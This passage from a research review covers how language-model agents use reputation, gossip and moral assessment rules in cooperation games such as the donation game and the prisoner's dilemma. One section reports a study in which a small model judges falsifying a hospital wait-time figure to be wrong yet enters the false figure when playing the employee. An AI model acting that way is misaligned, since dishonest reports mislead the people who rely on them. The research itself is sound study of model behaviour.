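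The evidence that the two families differ is weaker than the evidence that agents respond to a partner's record. Jung and colleagues report reputation sensitivity only as an average for each family, and one family has just three models and the other two. In another of their tests, which they report model by model, the three reasoning models differed widely from one another.

That other test, of direct reciprocity, had each agent play 30 rounds against a simple program that was either generous or extortionate. The most generous program always cooperated after the agent cooperated, and sometimes after it defected. The most extortionate one never cooperated after the agent defected, and did so only 54% to 69% of the time after it cooperated. Qwen cooperated much more with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones, a gap of 0.53. The gap was 0.33 for DeepSeek and only 0.02 for Olmo.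 These three models belong to the same family, and their gaps vary so much that a difference of 0.16 between family averages is weak evidence about the effect of training a model to reason.

The chat models hardly distinguished between the programs. Gemma's gap was 0.07, and Llama's was −0.12, meaning it cooperated more with the extortionate programs than with the generous ones. Yet on average both models responded clearly to a stranger's reputation. Responding to a written score is therefore a different ability from adapting to a partner's treatment over many rounds, and probably an easier one, because the score already summarizes the evidence. Llama's behavior was also partly reasonable, since an agent that always cooperates with the most extortionate program averages about 1.9 points per round, while one that always defects gets 1.

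To measure general generosity, Jung and colleagues also ran trials without the score or the history. In these trials, reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and chat models 20%. But the set contained only ten such trials, too few to show that either family is more generous.

### Many rounds with changing partners

Reputation matters in theory because of what later partners will do, and a single round leaves that out. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, studied games in which agents met changing partners over many rounds and had a selfish reason to care about records. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without, and count these as six models. The agents played four games:

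- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 2. This is the donation game with both players acting as donors at the same time.
- **Public goods game.** This version has three players with one point each, and the common pot grows by half.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns 2 more than the lower price and the other earns 2 less, so each has a reason to undercut the other until both are at 2.
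- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest and the other decides, at the same time, whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing gives each 10 points. If the second player keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the second player gets 20. If nobody invests or shares, each gets 4.

The researchers told every agent to maximise its own total points. They labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on to stop models from recognising a famous game by its vocabulary. Each agent gave a percentage for each action, and a program then chose the action at random according to those percentages.

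In the reputation games, agents met a randomly chosen partner each round. They knew that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, which is more than enough for cooperation to be rational. In one version, each agent saw the results of its partner's last three rounds. The other version added second-order information about what the partner's earlier partners had done before those meetings, and about their partners in turn.

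For comparison, Tewolde and colleagues ran each game once with no mechanism, and over many rounds with a fixed partner. They also tried mediators and contracts. A mediator is a program with a public plan that plays for anyone who delegates their move to it. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. A contract attaches payments to actions. The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

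The following table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues give the overall averages on this scale, and the columns for single games show their point totals converted to it.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 ± 0.02 |
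| Partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 ± 0.14 |
| Record plus second-order information | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| Fixed partner | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 ± 0.14 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 ± 0.08 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 ± 0.04 |

Seeing a partner's record quadrupled cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but had no effect in the traveler's dilemma. The large gain in the trust game is harder to interpret because the score is based on the two players' combined payoff, which depends only on whether the first player invests. A score of 0.67 means that first players invested two thirds of the time, and it would be the same if every second player had kept the money.

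The error ranges in the last column match the standard error across the four games, so they mostly reflect how much the games differ. The ranges for a partner's own record (0.18 to 0.46) and a fixed partner (0.45 to 0.73) overlap slightly, but the evidence for a difference is stronger than this suggests, because the fixed partner did better in every game, by 0.16 to 0.36. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this result with a 2001 experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, in which people tended to give more under indirect than under direct reciprocity. But that experiment studied upstream indirect reciprocity, so it isn't a close comparison.

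It is much less certain that second-order information does harm. The two averages overlap widely. The version with only the partner's own record scored higher in all four games, but the differences in the prisoner's dilemma and the traveler's dilemma are small enough to be chance. When Tewolde and colleagues varied the length of the record and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, second-order information scored higher in two of five settings. Still, it clearly did not produce the benefit that theory would predict. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium when agents can see far enough back into the histories of their partners' partners, but the models had three rounds of such information and did not cooperate more.

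Differences between models in the reputation games are also within the error. When agents saw their partners' own records, average payoffs ranged from 0.20 for Gemini without reasoning to 0.40 for Qwen, with errors of 0.12 to 0.16. A model can also earn points by exploiting its partners, so a high payoff does not mean that it cooperated more.

Unlike reputation, mediators and contracts can make cooperation more rewarding than defection in the current round. Suppose a contract for the prisoner's dilemma requires anyone who defects to give the other player 2 points. Cooperating then earns 2 whatever the partner does, and defecting earns 1. An agent that has signed does not need to predict how strangers will interpret its record later. With a fixed partner, the reward for cooperating also comes later, but from a partner whose behavior the agent has observed directly.

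The gap between reputation and the other arrangements might be even wider in a population that adapts. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to better-performing models over 1,000 steps, and the average rose to 0.99 or more with a fixed partner, a mediator or a contract, as the weaker models lost users. They could not run the same simulation for reputation because it has no separate payoff for each pairing of models.

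### Newcomers, cooperators and defectors

Tewolde and colleagues also broke down each model's moves by what its partner had done in the previous round. In the reputation games, agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history yet, which is the opposite of what we would expect if agents rewarded good records.

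Agents still preferred cooperators to defectors, at least in the prisoner's dilemma with partners' own records. They cooperated 41% of the time there overall. If they had cooperated 20% of the time or less in every round after the first, the overall rate would have been at most 37%, even if every agent had cooperated in round one. So agents must have cooperated more often with recent cooperators than with recent defectors, which means their reputation sensitivity was positive.

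The comparison with newcomers mixes reputation with time. Partners lack a history only in round one, when the agent has had no bad experiences either. By round two, it may have cooperated and received nothing, and the prompt listed its own past rounds and points next to the partner's. An agent that became warier after a loss would cooperate less with everyone from then on, including partners with good records. This reaction to its own treatment would produce the observed pattern even in an agent that valued good records.

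"Just cooperated" is also a weak sign of a good reputation, because the agent could see three rounds and the partner might have defected in the first two. Comparing partners who cooperated in all three rounds with partners who defected in all three would be closer to the test in *SODE*. Because the researchers drew partners at random, two agents could also meet again. In the published sample prompt, an agent meets the same partner in two consecutive rounds, so some of the reactions to partners' records may have been direct reciprocity.

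Another hint comes from the models' written reasoning, which Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort into 15 kinds of justification. Arguments from reciprocity turned up occasionally in games with a fixed partner but not in the reputation games, where 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions. This is suggestive at best. GPT-5.2 was told that reciprocity meant responding to the other player's actions in kind, so it may not have counted responses to how that player had treated third parties. The explanations also may not reflect what drove the models' choices.

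### How sensitive agents can still fail to cooperate

The results of the two studies are easier to reconcile than they look, because one measures how agents respond to a given record and the other measures how well a whole population does. A simple model connects them. Suppose that agents look only at their partner's last move. They cooperate with probability d if it was a defection and with probability d + G if it was cooperation, so G is their reputation sensitivity. If a share p of the agents cooperated in one round, the share that cooperates in the next is

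p′ = d + Gp,

and over time it settles at

p* = d/(1 − G).

The reasoning models in *SODE* had a G of 0.532. If agents with that G cooperate with 10% of recent defectors, which is in the middle of the range that Tewolde and colleagues found, cooperation settles at 21%, wherever it starts. For example, if 80% of agents cooperate in round one, 53% do so in round two and 38% in round three.

Tewolde and colleagues played exactly 15 rounds and weighted each one by the chance of reaching it, so the first three rounds make up half the score. Those weights give this example an average of a little over 40%, close to the 41% in their prisoner's dilemma. The match is partly luck, since the 80% is a guess and the value of G comes from other models. But the example shows that a population can be quite sensitive to reputation and still cooperate little.

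This happens because one refusal leads to others, a known weakness of image scoring. Punishing defectors cannot stop this decline, but in the model, reliably cooperating with cooperators does. With G = 0.532, agents cooperate with only 63% of recent cooperators. If they raised that to 95% and still cooperated with 10% of recent defectors, overall cooperation would settle at 67% instead of 21%. The agents in *CoopEval* punished defectors firmly but rewarded cooperators unreliably, much as Leng and Yuan found for GPT-4.

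In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, agents other than the Gemini models defected or undercut in 50% to 100% of first rounds. Most agents therefore entered the second round with a bad record, and there were few good reputations to reward. In *SODE*, the researchers wrote the records, so there were as many good partners a third of the way into the experiment as at the start.

Differences in design, most obviously the format of the record, may also have changed how sensitive the agents were to it. Jung and colleagues provided a single number and a short list of the moves behind it, written as C and D. Tewolde and colleagues provided raw results with neutral labels, so the agent had to work out which action was cooperative. With second-order information, the record became a tree of nested matches. Shorter records gave somewhat better results, which fits Vallinder and Hughes's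 decision to keep theirs short. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because agents with a fixed partner read the same kind of raw list and cooperated 77% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma.

The instruction to maximise points probably mattered more. Tewolde and colleagues gave it in every game, and without a mechanism their agents cooperated only 10% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents with this goal should cooperate with a good partner only if they expect a later reward. Jung and colleagues gave a similar instruction in their longer games, but it does not appear in their published template for the reputation test. If they left it out of that test, the models could have followed any habit of conditional cooperation they had picked up in training.

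The models in *SODE* are also much smaller than most of those in *CoopEval*, and may be less likely to identify defection as the dominant choice in a single round. Neither study varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed. The obvious experiment would be to show the score cards from *SODE* to the models from *CoopEval*, with and without the instruction to maximise points.

### An individual's record against the group's

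In both studies, only a partner's record distinguished it from other partners. Outside such experiments, an agent may also know which group a partner belongs to and how that group behaves. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) used 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models to examine what happens when a partner's record conflicts with information about its group.

Chen put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. Over ten rounds, each agent repeatedly divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It then made a series of one-off decisions in which it could also keep points for itself. Chen measured favoritism as the points an agent gave the recipient from its own group minus the points it gave the recipient from the other group.

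To test how agents handle conflicting information, Chen replaced the ten rounds with a scripted history in which each group favored its own members. But the candidate from the agent's own group had never given the agent more than 2 points out of 10, while the candidate from the other group had given it 8 to 10. Favoritism would be positive if the agent followed the groups' general conduct and negative if it followed the individual records.

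The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more weight to the individual's record than to the group, with favoritism ranging from −1.3 for GPT-4o to about −8.9 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The four smallest OpenAI models gave more weight to the group, by as much as 4.3 points for GPT-4.1 Mini. Among the Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 followed the individual's record, at −4.8 and −4.0, while Haiku 4.5 was close to zero.

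Results near the middle are sensitive to how the task is presented. Chen hid the group labels during the final choice, although the agent could still find each candidate's group in its history. When the labels were visible, GPT-4o's result rose from −1.3 to +1.4 and GPT-4.1's from −1.6 to +0.5. Rewording the prompt can also shift results by about 2 points for small and mid-sized models. The strongest models' results are well outside that range.

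These records describe how each candidate had treated the agent itself, so the test shows direct reciprocity at least as much as a response to reputation. Another of Chen's experiments comes closer to testing reputation, because the agent was not the victim. After the ten rounds, the agent learned that a member of its own group had been caught cheating in a tournament. 14 of the 15 OpenAI models then gave the cheat about 0 points out of 10, and 14 hardly changed how they treated the rest of the group.

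Some of that drop could have had other causes, because news about a member can change how much the member seems to need. Several models gave less to a member who had won honestly, on the grounds that a winner needed the points less. GPT-4.1 went from 6.9 points to 3.9. Comparing winners with each other removes this problem, and on seven of eight models, a winner who had cheated received 4.8 to 6.4 points fewer than one who had won honestly. The two differed only in how they had treated others, so this large gap is fairly direct evidence that the models respond to reputation.

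Chen's results also show that generosity and sensitivity to a partner's record can change separately. With no history, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their 10 points. After they watched others share for ten rounds, most models kept less than 3, so the history made them more generous overall and more selective about whom they gave to.

Experiments in which agents create their own records can fail to show whether agents respond to those records, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. When Chen let it play the ten rounds freely, it split its points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions and showed almost no favoritism. When given the script with a stingy insider and a generous outsider, it favored the outsider by 7.5 points. The model responded strongly to how individuals had behaved, but in free play the agents shared so evenly that there were almost no differences between their records to respond to.

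## How models judge who deserves a good reputation

A record of past actions becomes a reputation only when someone judges it. The hardest acts to judge are refusals to help someone with a bad reputation, which may look selfish to one observer and deserved to another. Pires and colleagues examined how language models judge such acts, because people already ask chatbots for advice about others and may come to leave some of these judgements to chatbots. Nearly all of the 21 models they tested gave the same judgements of acts towards recipients with good reputations, but judgements of acts towards recipients with bad reputations varied widely between models.

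### Judging an act and acting on the judgement

A model that condemns a refusal may still refuse when it is the donor. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency with 248 short scenarios in which somebody has a reason to break a moral rule. In one, Dana has to report a hospital's average emergency-room wait. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. The small open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently chose the honest figure when asked what Dana should do, but entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts when told that it was Dana.

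In the scenarios that passed screening, about one in five of OLMo's actions were ones it had judged wrong. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also acted against its own judgements. Tulu 3, which another developer built from the same base model as Llama but trained differently afterwards, showed no detectable gap between its judgements and its actions.

Comparing the models' judgements with their actions isn't quite fair, because they could reason before judging but had to act by replying with a single letter. When Reblitz-Richardson had OLMo and Llama think about the stakes before acting, their choices moved back towards their judgements. The lack of reasoning doesn't fully explain the mismatch, though, because OLMo contradicted itself less often in matching scenarios that used the same formats but removed the pressure.

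Models can also blame someone without treating them any worse. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked people and 19 model configurations which of two patients should get a kidney, when one had damaged their own health. People held that patient accountable, while models tended to choose at random. The models that think before answering deliberately set responsibility aside in their written reasoning. A model that calls a recipient bad may therefore still help them.

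### From 43,200 verdicts to an assessment rule

Pires and colleagues asked models only to judge people. A typical prompt tells the model that it knows two people, Wei and Alice, and that it thought Alice was bad when it last saw her with someone. Alice now needs money to eat and asks Wei for help, which would cost Wei less than it would benefit Alice, but Wei refuses. The model must then judge Wei in one word, "good" or "bad".

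The researchers varied every part of this story. With 16 names, there are 240 ways to choose a donor and a recipient. Two acts, two reputations for the recipient, nine contexts and five phrasings bring the total to 240 × 2 × 2 × 9 × 5 = 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 for each combination of act and reputation. The researchers counted "good" as 1, "neutral" as one half and "bad" as 0, discarded other answers, and averaged the scores for each combination. These four averages make up the model's assessment rule.

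The table shows these averages for 12 of the models, as the percentage of verdicts that were "good". A pure image scorer would have 100, 0, 100 and 0.

| Model | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 0 | 96 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 3 | 100 | 31 |
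| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 15 | 100 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 100 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 25 | 97 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 3 | 84 | 68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 3 | 62 | 70 |
| Grok 2 | 100 | 0 | 72 | 51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 2 | 27 | 83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96 | 0 | 46 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 85 | 100 | 84 |

Every model except Llama 2 7B usually praised helping a good recipient and condemned refusing one. Llama 2 7B approved of nearly everyone. Most models also praised helping a bad recipient and differed mainly in how often they excused refusing one, which puts them between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B fell between image scoring and shunning, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no clear rule when judging how donors treated bad recipients.

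In most families, the newer or larger model was closer to simple standing. Approval of refusing a bad recipient rose from 31% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 69% for GPT-4o, and from 14% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also approved more refusals of good recipients, so some of this increase is general leniency. The difference between the approval rates for refusing bad and good recipients shows how much the recipient's reputation matters. It grew from 28 to 49 percentage points for GPT and from 13 to 48 for Claude, but shrank from 67 to 48 between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

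Pires and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero, so an average near 50% mostly reflects different verdicts on different stories rather than random answers. The prompts also don't state why the recipient was bad. A model may have excused a refusal because it interpreted "bad" as dangerous or unpleasant rather than as having refused to help others. Simple standing and stern judging were designed for recipients who had refused to help others.

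Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to give a verdict, mostly when the donor had refused to help or when the story didn't state the costs and benefits. Models were more forgiving of refusals in stories that left these out, so with those answers missing, the published averages may understate how often these two would excuse a refusal.

These verdicts poorly predict how the same models play. GPT-4o approved of every gift to a good recipient, yet GPT-4o agents gave very little in the generational donation game. Llama 3.1 8B condemned 99% of refusals to help bad recipients, yet in the single-round test by Jung and colleagues, it was one of the two chat models that, on average, cooperated much less with low-reputation strangers.

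### What the verdicts would do to a population

Pires and colleagues compared the rules by simulating 100 people who play the donation game and adopt a language model's judgments. Each person always helps, never helps, or helps only recipients with a good reputation. Everyone else observes each encounter and judges the donor. Intended gifts fail 1% of the time, and observers make the wrong judgment 1% of the time.

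Reputations settle before anyone changes strategy. People then compare earnings in pairs, and one copies the other with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is how much more the other person earns and β, set to 1, measures how strongly earnings matter. Occasionally someone picks a strategy at random instead. The cooperation level is the long-run share of encounters that end in a gift.

When b was five times c and everyone agreed on reputations, this simulation produced the cooperation levels given earlier for the four textbook rules, from 24% under shunning to 96% under stern judging. Most of the language models' rules would produce levels between those of image scoring (about 50%) and simple standing (about 75%). Only Llama 3.3 70B's rule came close to the maximum.

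The test by Glynatsi and colleagues helps explain why a rule can look sensible and still support little cooperation. A good reputation is worth b, which here is 5c. A donor is therefore better off helping a good recipient only if doing so raises the donor's chance of a good verdict by more than 20 percentage points, and better off refusing a bad recipient only if helping would raise that chance by less than 20 points.

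Llama 2 7B fails the first condition, since helping a good recipient raises a donor's chance of a good verdict by only 15 points. The other 20 models pass it, but most fail the second. Under GPT-4o's rule, a donor who refuses a bad recipient saves c but loses about 1.6c in expected gifts, because the chance of a good verdict falls by 31 points. Donors would do better to help refusers, who would then have little reason to change. Only Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 pass both conditions. Grok 2 narrowly fails the second, with a drop of 22 points.

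This agrees with the finding that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 would support high cooperation even though neither follows a textbook rule. GPT-4o would support little cooperation, which Pires and colleagues attribute to its approving of some refusals to give to good recipients. A person who never gives would therefore still keep a good reputation about a fifth of the time when the recipient is good.

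The simulation assumes that everyone consults the same model and accepts all of its judgments. Pires and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would do this. The cooperation levels are therefore useful for comparing rules but do not predict how chatbot advice would affect a society.

### How one disagreement spreads

The ranking changes when reputations are private, meaning each person keeps their own opinion of everyone else. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022) explain in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* that these opinions can diverge because people see different events, make mistakes or use different rules. The donor acts on their own opinion of the recipient, and each observer judges the donor using the observer's own opinion of the recipient.

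Suppose Ana and Ben both use stern judging and agree about everyone except Carl, whom Ana considers good and Ben considers bad. If Dora helps Carl, Ana judges her good for helping a good person, and Ben judges her bad for helping a bad one. If she refuses, their verdicts are reversed, so they disagree about her either way. When Emil then chooses whether to help Dora, Ana and Ben will disagree about him too.

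A disputed person can lose that status by acting towards somebody about whom Ana and Ben agree. Without new mistakes, disagreement therefore has no tendency to grow or shrink on average, although *We both think you did wrong* (2023) notes that even a single disagreement can spread through a population. New mistakes push it upwards. Let x be the share of people about whom Ana and Ben disagree, and let e be each observer's chance of a mistake. The chance that exactly one of them makes a mistake is m = 2e(1 − e), so after a donor acts, they disagree about that donor with probability

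x(1 − m) + (1 − x)m.

This is larger than x whenever x is below one half, so disagreement rises towards one half even if mistakes are rare. With a 1% error rate, Ana and Ben would start in full agreement. They would disagree on a quarter of the population after everyone had been a donor about 17 times, and on about 43% after 50 times.

At one half, knowing Ana's opinion doesn't help predict Ben's. Uchida and Sasaki (2013) reached the same end point in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, with people judging one another good at random half the time. They attribute the collapse to the lack of any way to repair a disagreement between two observers. Donors who follow such opinions help refusers as often as givers, so refusing no longer reduces a player's chance of being helped.

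Stern judging fails here because it allows only one right way to treat each recipient, so when observers disagree about a recipient, no act by the donor can satisfy both sides. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, credited the rule's success with public reputations to this same lack of ambiguity.

Under image scoring, Ana and Ben disagree about Dora only if one of them makes a mistake, which happens about 2% of the time in this example. Under simple standing, which lies in between, both consider Dora good if she helps Carl, but if she refuses, Ana blames her and Ben does not.

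In the simulations with private reputations, cooperation collapsed under Llama 3.3 70B's rule but held up under Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Pires and colleagues found that only rules near image scoring sustained substantial cooperation when reputations were private, so newer models' shift towards simple standing would hurt cooperation in that setting, though it would help when reputations are public.

Most real groups fall between these extremes because people talk. In the simulations, gossip means that a randomly chosen person adopts someone else's opinion. After T exchanges in a population of Z, the share of the original disagreements that remains is e^(−T/Z). In a group of 100, 37% of them remain after 100 exchanges and 5% after 300.

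Other theoretical work is less pessimistic about private opinions. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity with private assessment* (Perret, Krellner and Han, 2021) found that some rules suppress disagreement and sustain cooperation if interactions continue long enough. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) found that graded opinions can also help. The prompts used to test language models ruled out graded opinions by allowing only "good" or "bad" as answers.

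People who use the same language model may still disagree about who deserves a good reputation. If Ana tells a stern-judging model that Carl is good and Ben tells it that Carl is bad, it will give them opposite verdicts on Dora when she helps Carl or refuses to. Using different models creates further disagreement. GPT-4o approved of 69% of refusals to help bad recipients and Claude 3.5 Haiku approved of 14%, so two users who agreed about every recipient would still get conflicting verdicts on at least 55% of these refusals.

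### Names, contexts and instructions

Irrelevant details changed the verdicts too. Averaged over all models, changing the gender or region suggested by the names shifted approval rates by up to almost 10%. Models were more forgiving when a woman refused to help a man than when a man refused to help a woman. Approval rates varied more by region when the donor and recipient seemed to come from different regions.

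Context had a larger effect. Models were almost 40% less likely to excuse refusing a bad recipient when the story included a concrete need and the costs and benefits than when someone simply wanted help. That may be reasonable, since refusing someone money for food is worse than refusing an unspecified favour. But it also means that the averages depend on the researchers' mix of stories. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged consistently across stories, while Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B varied a lot, so even the one model close to stern judging did not apply that rule reliably.

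Pires and colleagues also tried to steer four models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, by adding one of four instructions to the prompt:

- **Universalisation** asked the model to consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged as it did. Llama 3.1 8B then approved of only 2% of gifts to good recipients, down from 85%.
- **Empathising** asked what the model would have done in the donor's place. Phi-4's approval of refusing bad recipients rose from 53% to 84%, but Llama 3.1 8B became harsher, even towards donors who had helped good recipients.
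- **Signalling** asked whether the verdict clearly rewarded cooperation and discouraged refusal. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of refusing bad recipients fell from 70% to 30%.
- **Motivation** said that verdicts could influence other people's choices and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. All four models moved towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro approved of helping bad recipients 87% of the time instead of 62%, and of refusing them 44% of the time instead of 70%.

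Qwen 2.5 7B barely reacted to any of them, with no approval rate changing by more than 7 points.

The motivation prompt could easily backfire when reputations are public. Gemini 1.5 Pro's original rule gave donors a reason to refuse bad recipients, but under the rule it produced with this prompt, helping a bad recipient raises the chance of a good verdict by 43 points, which is above the 20-point limit. The models seem to have interpreted maximising cooperation as judging every cooperative act to be good. The same change would probably help if reputations were private.

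### Judging members of a group

All 21 of these models date from early 2025 or before. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two later models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a three-player public goods game between September and December 2025.

Wei and colleagues first worked out which rules can sustain cooperation in such a game. An observer may consider the player's own reputation, how many of the other two players are good, and whether the player contributed. That makes 12 situations and 2¹², or 4,096, rules. They paired each rule with every possible strategy and found 128 pairs that kept cooperation high even when the pot grew by only 10%. All 128 follow a principle they call "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players should contribute when both others are good, and a good player may withhold when exactly one of the others is bad.

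The second half of the principle matters most when a free rider first appears in a cooperative group. Free riders are still rare then, so the other players nearly always meet them one at a time. A rule that lets players withhold only when both others are bad would take effect too late.

Wei and colleagues then described each of the 12 situations to the two language models 50 times and asked whether the action was acceptable. With only basic information about the game, both models judged much like image scorers, approving of contributions and disapproving of withholding in almost every situation. In a second prompt, the researchers added the principles shared by the leading eight rules for two players. In a third, they asked for judgements that would sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and mentioned that withholding can be an acceptable sanction.

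Both additions made the models less willing to approve of helping bad players and more willing to approve of withholding help, especially when both other players were bad. Even with these additions, the models approved of a good player withholding help from a group with one bad member in only a minority of cases. According to Wei and colleagues' analysis, free riders could invade a group that relied on such judgments.

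Reluctance to approve in that situation is understandable, because withholding from the pot also hurts the innocent third player. But this can't explain the basic results, since the models mostly disapproved of withholding even when both other players were bad. In that respect they were closer to GPT-3.5 Turbo than to GPT-4o in the two-player stories. This seems to reverse the earlier trend towards simple standing.

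The wording may be responsible. Wei and colleagues called the actions X and Y to avoid loaded terms, but they described X as voluntarily shouldering a personal burden to enable a shared outcome, which sounds admirable. Replacing the letters with "cooperate" and "defect" produced a similar pattern. Repeating a question 50 times with randomness set to zero also shows little about how verdicts would change with different wording. Pires and colleagues, by contrast, varied names, contexts and phrasing. Giving GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the original two-player stories would show whether models' judgements have changed or whether the verdicts differ only because the questions do.

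## What happens when agents tell each other about their partners

In the experiments so far, a program kept an accurate record of past actions and showed it to the next partner. Without such a program, agents know only what they have seen themselves and what others tell them. An agent can then learn how a partner it has never met has behaved only through gossip, meaning talk about someone who is absent. Giardini, Balliet and colleagues (2022), in *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, consider gossip important in large groups, where people can directly observe only a few of the others. They also list dishonest gossip as an unsolved problem.

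Two experiments with language-model agents produced seemingly conflicting results on how much gossip matters. In a donation game run by Zhu and colleagues, gossip raised cooperation from 0% to 100% for one model. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), found that removing gossip lowered cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma only from 93% to 90%.

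### A public log of messages

Zhu and colleagues call their system the Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network, or ALIGN. A donor who gives loses 1 unit, and the recipient gains 5. Only the recipient sees what the donor did. The recipient then chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of up to 150 words to the whole group. The message stays in a log that every later donor can read.

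In one message, Kate praised John for his gift and hoped he would set an example for the community. In another, Luke wrote that Max's repeated refusals undermined trust and called for harsh criticism. In the condition without gossip, recipients send no messages. Because no two agents meet twice, donors in this condition know nothing about a recipient's past behavior.

The prompt describes the game as endless, but the program stopped it after 36 pairings. Nine agents form only 36 different pairs, and the same two agents could not meet twice, so no pairings were left. Each agent played eight rounds, on average four of them as donor, which is why the published image scores (gifts minus refusals) range only from −4 to +4.

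"Endless" therefore describes what the agents were told, and the experiment can test whether they respond to that description. It can't show that cooperation lasts, because each agent makes only about four decisions, which leaves little time for mistakes and retaliation to reduce cooperation.

### Eight models with and without messages

The table shows the percentage of decisions in which donors gave, with standard errors over five runs. Zhu and colleagues class the first four models as chat models and the last four as reasoning models. The last two columns give the results with parts of the prompt removed.

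| Model | No messages | Messages | Messages, no equilibrium hints | Messages, no reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 ± 2 | 98 ± 1 | 99 ± 1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 ± 8 | 99 ± 1 | 100 | 98 ± 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 ± 3 | 60 ± 22 | 91 ± 4 | 98 ± 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 ± 3 | 58 ± 16 | 100 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 ± 16 | 46 ± 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
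| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 ± 24 | 69 ± 14 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 ± 2 | 100 | 97 ± 2 |

Messages raised cooperation for every model, and six of the eight never gave without them. The standard errors for Gemini and Qwen are about as large as five runs can produce, so nearly all agents gave in some runs and almost none did in others. This fits the theory, in which everyone giving and everyone refusing are both equilibria when reports are public.

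The main runs included hints about how to find an equilibrium, such as checking whether a single deviation from a plan would raise an agent's payoff. Agents also wrote reflections on their strategy, which they could read in later rounds. Four models gave almost every time with or without these aids. The aids had large effects on the other four, but the effects differed between models. Without reflections, Kimi and Qwen stopped giving, which eliminated the whole effect of gossip, while Gemini and Llama gave almost every time.

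Success in the donation game did not always carry over to other games. In a prisoner's dilemma in which both players report on each other, gossip raised cooperation among Llama agents from 0% to only 17%. GPT-4o Mini agents cooperated 91% of the time without gossip and 95% with it.

Zhu and colleagues also set up a market with six sellers and six buyers, where the messages were product reviews. Making a high-quality product always cost the seller 1 unit more. The expensive customised version was a buyer's best choice only if they expected high quality. With reviews, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner sellers chose high quality 99% of the time, up from 11%, and buyers chose customised products 95% of the time, up from 8%. GPT-4o Mini sellers chose high quality only 13% of the time with reviews, and buyers never ordered a customised product.

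With messages, donors can learn about the recipient, and they also know that the recipient will report on them. In the main runs with DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, every donor gave every time, so recipients had no refusals to report. The log therefore couldn't have helped donors tell good partners from bad ones. They probably gave because they expected recipients to report a refusal.

### Who criticises and who stays neutral

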